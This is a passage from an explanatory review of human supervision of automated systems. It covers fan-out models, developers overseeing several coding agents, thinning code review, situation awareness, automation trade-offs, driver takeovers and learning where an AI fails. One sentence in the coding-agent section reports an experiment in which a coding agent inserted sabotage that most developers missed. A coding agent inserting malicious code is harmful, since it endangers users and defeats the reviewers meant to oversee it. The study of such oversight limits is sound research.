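The estimate assumes that systems need attention one after another, that they don't fail together, and that switching between them takes no time or effort. It also assumes that the person notices every problem at once and can work without a break.

| Change to the example | Calculation | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10/2 + 1 | 6 |
| Switching adds 1 minute to each check | 10/3 + 1 | 4.3 |
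| The person is busy at most 70% of the time | 0.7 × 6 | 4.2 |
| Reading the reasons doubles each check | 10/4 + 1 | 3.5 |
| Problems wait 3 minutes before the person responds | 10/(2 + 3) + 1 | 3 |

The last row uses Cummings and Mitchell's correction, which adds waiting time to the length of a check. This penalty is rough because a waiting system does not use up the person's time. They intended the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

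Systems rarely need help on a regular schedule. If both *N* and *I* vary randomly around their averages (following the exponential distribution, a standard choice in queueing theory), a person with six systems will be busy 81% of the time. A system that needs help will wait an average of nearly three minutes for attention. On average, about four of the six will be running, compared with five on the perfect schedule. With four systems, the person will be busy 60% of the time, the average wait will be 1.3 minutes, and about three systems will be running.

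**Simultaneous failures.** Queueing models like this one treat failures as independent. If a lost network connection stops all six systems at once, the last will wait ten minutes for the supervisor. Supervision may matter most in such cases, but adding staff for the average load helps little with them.

**Switching.** Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides a check into four parts: deciding which robot to attend to, recalling what it was doing, working out what to do next, and giving the command. The first takes longer with more robots, and the second takes longer when their situations are more varied, so *I* is not constant. If each additional system adds 15 seconds to every check, the person in the example can supervise about 4.5 systems instead of six.

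***N* also depends on the person.** Olsen and Wood first measured *N* by letting robots run until they got stuck, but this overestimated how long people left them alone. People redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short errands because they did not trust it with long ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the time a robot can work alone from the time a person thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

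Cummings and Mitchell's data suggest that these corrections are large. In the busy session, counting waiting times lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was smallest for the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Even with that version, operators overlooked drones that needed a new plan. Three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but unnoticed problems caused the most waiting in both sessions.

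### More agents and more kinds of agent

In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) varied the number and types of agents while keeping the number of tasks the same. Twelve undergraduates worked with an assistant that assigned uncrewed vehicles, a system that kept a ship on course, or both. They monitored either one agent at a time or two at once.

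| Average score | One at a time, same type | One at a time, different types | Two at once, same type | Two at once, different types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.6 | 41.0 | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 24.7 | 25.3 | 18.2 | 15.1 |

Monitoring two agents at once raised workload by about 8.5 points, although people did no more tasks in total. Mixing agent types added less than three points. Mixing them significantly reduced situation awareness only when people monitored both agents together, presumably because they had to keep two sets of rules in mind. The standard fan-out formula does not account for this effect because it assumes that all the systems are alike. The researchers did not report accuracy for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the extra workload led to more mistakes.

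In a second experiment with 22 undergraduates, a more transparent display lowered workload from about 42 to 36 and raised accuracy from about 75% to 82%. Workload fell despite the extra reading because the display did some of the participants' work for them. The plainer version of the vehicle assistant gave the formulas for scoring each vehicle but not the results, which the richer version showed. The ship system's richer display helped participants diagnose faults. A system's reasons can reduce workload when they replace something the operator would otherwise have to work out, but they can increase it when they are just one more thing to read, as happened with a more transparent display for the Army aviators mentioned earlier.

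### Directing several coding agents

Programmers who supervise several coding agents at once now face the same problem as drone operators. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at Microsoft who often ran several agents in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three at once, and most ran between two and four. The formula *N*/*I* + 1 would give three if the time an agent could work alone (*N*) were twice the time each check took (*I*).

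Their problems were much like those of the drone operators. They forgot what they had asked each agent to do, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer they hadn't known it needed. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification.

Some developers manage more agents by choosing tasks that need less attention. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) works on three to eight projects at a time. He saves large refactoring jobs, which reorganize existing code and take an agent one to two hours, for times when he expects to be distracted. In fan-out terms, he increases *N* when he has little time for checks.

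Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run in parallel, keeps a log for each agent, and shows on a dashboard which agents need input. Sixteen developers worked on two small software projects for 20 minutes each, one with the tool and one without. They finished an average of 5.7 of six tasks with the tool and 4.2 without it, and ran 3.3 agents at their peak with it and 2.3 without. They said they would be comfortable supervising four agents in future with the tool, compared with 2.6 without it.

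However, participants did not feel significantly more in control or better at redirecting the agents. The tool mostly helped them notice sooner that an agent needed something and recall faster what it was doing, but it did not help them judge the agent's code more quickly. The experiment also left out code review, so people may not be able to manage the extra agent once they have to read its code.

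Data on approval habits suggest that many people limit how much they check. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they look, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, perhaps because they read plans more closely, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. The testers' results are better evidence of careless approval, because the right answer was known. Long and colleagues describe another experiment, with over 100 developers, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

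Approving fewer steps can still be a sensible use of attention. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent run for longer without approval for each action, but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. This replaces many shallow checks with fewer, better-chosen ones, but whether it is safer depends on how often users can notice problems without checking each step.

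### Reviewing twice as much code

At most software companies, a colleague reviews each pull request (a proposed change to the shared code) before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of pull requests.

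Output grew faster than the capacity to review it. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human-written review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
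| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved the extra pull requests without it. An approval without comment leaves no evidence that anyone read the code, though it isn't necessarily careless, since some changes need no comment.

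AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. The AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. He et al. interpret this as a bottleneck in review, though the AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways that the adjustment for size missed.

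The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, fell slightly despite the thinner review. This is evidence against a sudden increase in code so bad that people had to remove it. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of review, because the revert rate depends on both how many defects developers submit and how many of them reviewers catch.

Suppose ten of every 100 changes once contained a serious defect, and reviewers caught six and missed four. If AI later halves the number of defects to five and reviewers catch only one, they still miss four. The revert rate stays the same, but the reviewers' catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. The revert rate could also have stayed the same because automated reviewers caught defects that people no longer did.

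Reverts also miss many problems, because developers often fix a bug with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Neither measure would capture code that works today but nobody understands.

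The company was a favourable case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new repositories, but human review has also become thinner elsewhere. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that in leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per line of code fell as output grew. They argue that the volume of output may overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes code that experts cannot understand.

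AI can help reviewers decide where to look. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a quarter of the developers surveyed used it to prioritize their attention among changes, and 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. But 89% reported checking whether AI comments on the code were valid, another task created by the automation.

A company could measure how well its people review code by planting known errors in a small sample of changes, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing the rest before release. Repeating this as the number of pull requests grows would show when reviewers start to miss more errors, which the revert rate can't show.

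## Situation awareness, degree of automation and handover of control

A developer who has approved an agent's code for a week without reading it may have to take over a program they don't know when the agent gets stuck. Human factors researchers would say that this developer lacks situation awareness, which Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next.

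A driver is on a motorway in a car that steers itself and normally keeps its distance. Sixty metres ahead, a lorry is crawling along with its hazard lights on, and the gap is closing by 15 metres every second. If the driver sees the lights and the gap, she has the first level of awareness. If she also understands that the lorry is far slower than her car and that the system has not reacted, she has the second. If she also foresees that she will hit the lorry in four seconds, she has the third. A driver reading her phone fails at the first level, while one who sees the lorry but assumes that the car has detected it too fails at the second.

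### Measuring awareness

The standard way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask the participant questions. Endsley's version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). A researcher might ask a driver how far away the nearest vehicle was, whether her car was slowing down, and whether she would hit anything in the next five seconds if nobody acted. The researcher then scores her answers against the simulator's record.

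Freezing the simulation prevents people from looking up the answers and means they do not have to remember a whole session. But it works only where researchers can pause the task, and they decide what counts as awareness when they choose the questions. Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier, but a driver who has not noticed a lorry has no reason to rate her awareness as low.

Situation awareness is related to performance, though not closely. Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, pooled 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate positive association. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) had earlier pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26. Of the seven possible influences on awareness that Yuan and colleagues examined, the type of task had the strongest association with it.

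A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. If awareness and performance both follow bell curves, someone with above-average awareness will perform above average about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation also varied widely, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.60. Bakdash and colleagues warn that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. This matters for research on transparency because several of the experiments described earlier measured awareness but not team performance.

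### The circularity objection

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned against using loss of situation awareness as a circular explanation. For example, an investigator might conclude that a pilot flew a working aircraft into a mountain because he lost situation awareness, when the only evidence that he lost it is the crash. Flach thought the term useful for describing a phenomenon that researchers should study, but not as the name of a cause.

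Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, make a broader complaint about concepts such as complacency, their main example. They argue that these concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into parts that researchers can measure. They also argue that no observation could prove the resulting explanations wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They would rather study what people do than infer uncertain states of mind.

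Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of situation awareness, workload and trust. Researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, physiology or self-ratings, and can distinguish it from performance. In their view, claims about these concepts can therefore be disproved.

The freeze method supports their reply. Researchers score awareness before they know whether the person will make a mistake, so the score could fail to predict mistakes. The modest correlation between awareness and performance also supports the reply, because two names for the same thing would correlate almost perfectly. But a modest correlation also means that awareness explains less of performance than its popularity suggests.

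An accident investigator has no freeze scores, so Flach's objection stands if the only evidence of lost awareness is the accident itself. The investigator still has to find out what the crew could see and why they misread it. The explanation may not lie with one person. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to a later article by Dekker, argues that systems, rather than people, lose situation awareness. In a cockpit, for example, an instrument may show the correct altitude without either pilot noticing.

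### Out of the loop

Automation can reduce situation awareness by removing the work that maintained it. Operators who have stopped making decisions may struggle to take over when the automation fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. They may also have lost manual skill, but this is a separate cause, since operators whose skills are intact can still be out of the loop.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) varied how much an expert system automated people's decisions in a simulated navigation task, from not at all to fully, and then had the system fail. With more automation, people had lower situation awareness and performed worse after the failure, although their workload did not clearly differ. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to people switching from actively processing information to passively receiving it. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System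 Performance* (2014) likewise warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a poor design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome.

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had to take over from automation without warning. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of the Airbus A330 as it flew overnight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand while the captain was resting. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled. The crew never recognized the stall. Less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

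The crew did lose situation awareness, but the investigators' details explain more. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped as the stall deepened, because the aircraft was flying so slowly that its computers rejected the sensor readings. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right correction, the readings became valid and the warning started again. These details identify a fault that engineers can fix, which "lost awareness" alone does not.

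### Four stages of automation

How far an operator is out of the loop depends on which parts of the job the system does. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues divided automation into four stages:

| Stage | What the system does | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathers and filters data | Highlights the lorry ahead |
| Information analysis | Works out what the data mean | Warns of a collision in four seconds |
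| Action selection | Recommends or chooses an action | Recommends braking instead of changing lanes |
| Action implementation | Carries the action out | Brakes |

A system can also do more or less within a stage. When selecting an action, it might list some options, recommend one, act unless the driver objects, or act without asking. The degree of automation rises as a system takes on later stages or does more within a stage.

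The degree of automation only ranks systems. A car that recommends braking is more automated than one that only warns of a collision, but nobody can say by how much. Some systems can't be ranked against each other because one does more at the early stages and the other does more at a later stage. For example, one car might detect and interpret everything but leave every choice to the driver, while another recommends actions based on what the driver tells it.

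### What more automation gains and loses

Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to help while the system works and hurt when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) cite their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments as the main evidence for it.

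For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the versions of a system by degree of automation and by how well people did with them. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). If there are no ties, a tau of 0.51 means that the two rankings put about three-quarters of all pairs of versions in the same order. The *p*-values come from tests of whether the average tau differs from zero in the direction the researchers predicted.

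| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task, after automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Other tasks, automation working | 8 | 0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation went with better routine performance, worse performance after a failure, and lower awareness. The benefit is much better established than the costs. One-sided tests are defensible here because the researchers had predicted each direction, but two-sided tests would double the *p*-values, to 0.06 for performance after a failure and 0.10 for awareness, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

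The circularity objection also applies to the awareness result. Besides using answers to freeze questions, the meta-analysis counted some errors as signs of lost awareness, such as following wrong advice or missing a problem that the automation had not reported. Experiments that measured awareness by these errors cannot show that losing awareness causes them.

The drawbacks of automation seemed greatest when a system went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This pattern is plausible because people who still choose the action have to keep thinking about the situation. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, worked on both. The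 boundary is a reasonable hypothesis for designers to consider, but the evidence for it is thin.

If the trade-off is real, the right degree of automation depends on how often the system fails. Suppose a higher degree saves *g* minutes on each routine job but costs *l* extra minutes when the system fails, which happens with probability *p*. The higher degree is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*)*g* > *pl*

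If an automated system saves 2 minutes per job but each failure adds 98 minutes, it is worthwhile as long as it fails on fewer than 2% of jobs. A more reliable system has a lower failure rate, *p*, but the loss per failure, *l*, may rise if its operators check it less and seldom have to take over. If *l* tripled, the system would have to fail on fewer than about 0.7% of jobs to be worthwhile. When a failure can kill people, *l* is enormous, so failures would have to be far rarer.

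### A test in a nuclear simulator

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three studied experts in realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore looked for the trade-off among expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. A computerized system guided the crews through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system. They worked manually or with one of three degrees of automation, and had to respond when a valve failed to close.

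More automation did not significantly worsen the crews' response to the stuck valve, and it improved their situation awareness by the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues object that the lumberjack effect concerns cases where the automation itself breaks down or makes a mistake, whereas in this study the valve failed and the procedure system kept working. An assistant that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and it might help more if it does more of the work.

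Wickens and colleagues also criticize the awareness measure, for which operators judged how important various readings were in a given situation. An operator can know from training that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they were more out of the loop with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning dismissed these ratings too readily. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the gains from automation with the losses.

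Finally, the study had eight crews in each of its counterbalanced conditions, which may have been too few to detect a difference. A comparison based on eight crews would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time if the true difference were half a standard deviation, so a nonsignificant result would be weak evidence that no difference exists.

These objections show that the study did not refute the lumberjack effect, but they do not show that the effect applies in control rooms. Plant equipment fails too, and designers need to know how automation affects the crew's response when it does. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, also question whether the existing data are suitable for design decisions in complex workplaces. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear whether the effect applies in such workplaces.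 In a better test, the procedure system itself would skip a step, and the experimenters would then freeze the simulation and ask the crew what state the plant is in.

### Automation that changes its own degree

Adaptive automation might avoid a fixed trade-off by taking over tasks when the operator is busy and handing them back when the operator is no longer busy. In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to shift a task.

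Besides lower workload, Johnson's analysis of 35 studies found improvements of about 0.35 standard deviations in task performance and 0.30 in safety measures, such as noticing critical events and recovering from failures. The benefits were largest when the system responded to the operator's state, such as signs of high workload. They were smallest and least consistent when it responded to a drop in performance, perhaps because the operator was already struggling by then.

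These figures are approximate, and it is hard to tell what produced the benefits. Some studies compared adaptive automation with fixed automation, but others compared it with manual control, where any useful automation might have helped. Johnson also counted systems that the operator switches as adaptive, so the averages do not show whether the operator or the system should decide when to switch.

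### Twenty-four aviators

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested that choice directly in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report dated November 2025. The participants were 24 qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. They did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, setting radios, keeping a moving marker on target and managing fuel.

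The system estimated each aviator's workload from the combination of tasks in progress, not from physiological signals. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the system offered to take over whichever task would relieve the aviator most. When it fell below a lower threshold, the system offered to give a task back. In the voluntary version, a switch changed colour and the aviator decided what to do. In the forced version, the system made the change itself, and the aviator could not override it. The automation was deliberately imperfect, with a target score of 85% on the tracking task and 80% on the other three.

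The display was either opaque or transparent. The opaque display showed aviators only the switches for each task. The transparent display added a panel with their estimated workload and the thresholds for switching, and let them partly adjust how the system made its decisions. Each aviator used all four combinations for ten minutes each, in varying order. The simulation froze at intervals so that aviators could answer questions about the situation, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

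| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload rating (NASA-TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

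Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload and reduced awareness, and that voluntary handovers preserved awareness and improved trust. They recommend opaque displays and voluntary handovers as the default. The evidence is considerably better for voluntary handovers than for opaque displays.

Comprehension was 0.20 higher on average when aviators made their own decisions about handovers of control. The report's test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.27, so the small sample is not a serious problem for this result. Radio scores were also much better, at about 69 instead of 44.

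It is less clear what the comprehension score measured. One question was about which tasks the automation had handled in the previous round. Aviators who had flipped the switches themselves would remember this better, whether or not they understood the rest of the situation. Perception scores were about 0.09 lower with voluntary handovers, also a statistically significant difference.

The evidence on trust is weaker. Voluntary handovers made no significant difference to trust ratings. Only one of the seven trust measures differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons: aviators looked less at the automated fuel task when they had chosen the handover. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust. But the automation scored only about 80%, so looking less could also be complacency.

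**The transparent display.** The report's averages do not support its conclusion about workload. Workload ratings barely differed between displays. A combined statistical test of ten workload measures found a difference, but such a test doesn't by itself show which display was more demanding. Only multitasking efficiency and the score for responding to warning lights differed significantly on their own, and the aviators did better on both with the transparent display.

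The discrepancy may come from the scoring. Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers meant more workload, but in their discussion they seem to treat higher numbers as better performance. The table above shows the efficiency scores with this reversal undone.

The results on awareness were also mixed. With the transparent display, comprehension was about 0.08 lower, as the report concludes, but projection was much higher, averaging 0.63 compared with 0.29 for the opaque display, although the report states in several places that the opaque display improved it. One projection question was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with flying or with what the automation would do next. This experiment does not establish that transparency either harms or helps awareness.

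The panel was also transparent in an unusual sense. It explained why the system would shift a task, but not how well the system was doing the task or when it had made a mistake. In the experiments on uncrewed vehicles, transparent displays showed the reasons for a recommendation, which people could use to judge whether to accept it. An aviator who already feels overworked may gain little from a graph showing that their workload is high. Because the panel also added controls, the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the extra information.

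The sample matters most for how far the results apply. All but one of the aviators were men, the sessions were short, and a desktop simulator has none of the motion or danger of flight. Automation also handled tasks for only about 6% to 15% of the time on average. In an aircraft that flies itself for hours, the pilot would have much longer to lose situation awareness.

Even if voluntary handovers are generally better, the system sometimes has to take control without the crew's consent, such as when a pilot has fainted or there is no time to ask before avoiding a collision. Vogl and colleagues make an exception for such emergencies, but recommend that the system explain what it has done and let the crew take back control quickly.

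### Drivers taking back control

When an automated car reaches the limits of its system, the driver has to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

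Small differences in takeover time can determine whether a driver crashes. The driver approaching the lorry is 60 metres away from it and closing at 15 metres per second. If she starts braking after 2.7 seconds, about 20 metres remain, which is just enough to avoid the lorry if she brakes hard on a dry road. After 3.5 seconds, only 7.5 metres remain, and no ordinary car could slow down in time.

An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when nothing urgent was happening, and their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels almost 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Some of these drivers were probably slow because they had no reason to hurry, so the range overstates how long they would take in an emergency. But it shows that drivers use extra time when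 they have it, which is a reason to ask them early to take over.

Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they are in control. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably after taking over. A car that treats the handover as complete when it detects hands on the wheel may therefore withdraw assistance too soon.

Takeover times measured from a clear request are a best case. If the car fails to detect a lorry, it makes no request, and the driver has to notice the problem before she can begin to take over.

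## Skill, practice and knowledge of the system

Two drivers in the same model of car approach a slow lorry. One has driven for 20 years but does not know that the car sometimes fails to detect slow vehicles. She could easily steer around the lorry, but she looks up too late. The other passed his test last month but has read about this fault in the manual. He is watching when the gap starts to close, but he swerves and loses control.

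The experienced driver lacks an accurate mental model, which is an understanding of what a system does and where it fails. The new driver has one but lacks skill at the task. A person with a good mental model knows which of a system's outputs to question, but needs skill to work out whether they are wrong and what to do instead.

### Learning where an AI fails

In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied mental models with a game in which online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. (Their paper, *Beyond Accuracy*, shares its main title with the 2025 paper described earlier.) The researchers generated the right answers at random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves.

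For each object, a player could accept Marvin's recommendation or press a button that always gave the right answer but paid nothing. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. If Marvin was right 80% of the time, accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning when Marvin failed, for example on every object that was both red and square.

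Many players did learn when Marvin failed, though not always directly. One player had a version of Marvin that failed on small circles. She first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. It took her about 45 objects to work out that colour was irrelevant.

Teams scored higher when Marvin erred on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it erred on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because players had more possible error patterns to consider.

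Players also struggled when the errors were partly random. When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, players' choices still improved with practice. When it also failed on 15% of the other objects, only about half of the players made the best choice, and practice barely helped. But these players also had less reason to learn the rule, because accepting advice on an object outside the rule earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4. A cautious player might reasonably have pressed the button every time.

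The researchers hired 25 workers for each version and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. Some of the excluded workers may have tried and failed to find the rule, so the results may overstate how easily people learn.

Bansal and colleagues recommend considering both how many errors an AI makes and how predictable they are. Errors that follow a rule can still look random to the user if the rule depends on data that only the AI has. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

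### When an update makes the team worse

An update to an AI can make its user's mental model of it wrong, even if the update makes the AI more accurate overall. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

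This can harm the team, as in the following invented example. In every 1,000 patients, the old AI makes 50 mistakes, all in a group of 100 younger patients with unusual histories. The doctor knows this, so she decides those 100 cases herself and gets 90 right. She accepts the AI's other 900 predictions, which are all correct, so the team gets 990 right. The new AI makes only 20 mistakes, all on elderly patients. The doctor still decides the same 100 cases herself, making ten mistakes, and accepts the AI's 20 wrong predictions. The team now gets 970 right, while the new AI alone would get 980.

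The researchers tested this with the assembly-line game. After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors. For example, a Marvin that used to fail on all blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. These players scored higher than they would have without the update. For another group, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. These players scored lower than people who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new rule. Their performance eventually stabilized, so part of the loss was temporary.

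Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The newer model always performed better, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. The updates were unusually large, from 200 training examples to 5,000, so a routine update might change less.

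Developers can make updates more compatible by changing what they train the new model to minimize:

Training loss = *L* + λ*D*

Here *L* is the usual penalty for errors, *D* is the same penalty counted only on examples that the old model got right, and λ sets the weight given to these new errors. In the researchers' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more.

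Updates are a bigger problem when they come every few months, because users have little time to learn each version's weaknesses. A physician who consults an AI on ten patients a day uses it for about 600 cases in three months. If the AI is right 98% of the time, it makes about 12 errors before the next version arrives, and she may never find out about some of them. Marvin's players saw about 15 errors in the first half of the game and learned of each one immediately.

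### Teaching people where an AI fails

Developers could tell users about an AI's weaknesses instead of leaving them to learn by trial and error. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions of how well an AI does on particular groups of cases. Developers often already know this from testing. In experiments with 225 people, using fake reviews, satellite images and bird photographs, such descriptions could make people working with an AI more accurate. They helped people notice the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was strong.

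In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained people to judge when to rely on an AI. Their software finds groups of cases where people rely on the AI too much or too little, describes each group in words, and gives users practice examples with feedback. This training improved accuracy by about 5% when people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs, but it was less effective when they answered questions. Recommendations about when to trust the AI, given without the training, made people slower and less accurate.

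These programmes taught people about a specific AI. More general training may not be enough, since the physicians in Qazi's trial had taken a 20-hour course on language models and still did worse with flawed advice. But training on a specific AI can become outdated when that AI is updated.

### Bainbridge's argument

Knowing where a system fails is of limited use to someone who can no longer do its job. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can cause this problem:

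1. Designers automate a process partly because they consider its operators unreliable.
2. They cannot automate everything, so the operators keep whatever is left. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes her description of this as "an arbitrary collection of tasks".
3. Much of the operators' remaining work is to monitor the system and take over when it fails.
4. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilize the process and knowledge to diagnose the fault, and both fade without practice.
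5. Operators need these abilities most when something has gone wrong, which is when the work is hardest.

Bainbridge illustrates the fourth step with operators who move a process to a new level. Experienced operators need few actions, and the process settles smoothly. Inexperienced operators overcorrect, so the process swings above and below the target. After years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one.

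Bainbridge also points out that the first people to supervise an automated plant learned their skills by running it manually, but their successors will never have done so. She concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training because their operators get the least practice.

An operator's success rate can fall without any loss of skill. Suppose she solves 99% of 90 easy problems and 70% of 10 hard ones, for an overall rate of 96%. If automation takes over the easy problems, her rate immediately drops to 70%, though she is as skilled as before. To measure skill loss, researchers have to compare unaided work on similar cases.

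### Pilots flying by hand

Evidence from pilots supports Bainbridge's argument about knowledge better than her argument about manual skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised.

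The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognizing a failed instrument. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying. The researchers had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so they could not show how much skill each had lost.

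### Endoscopists before and after AI

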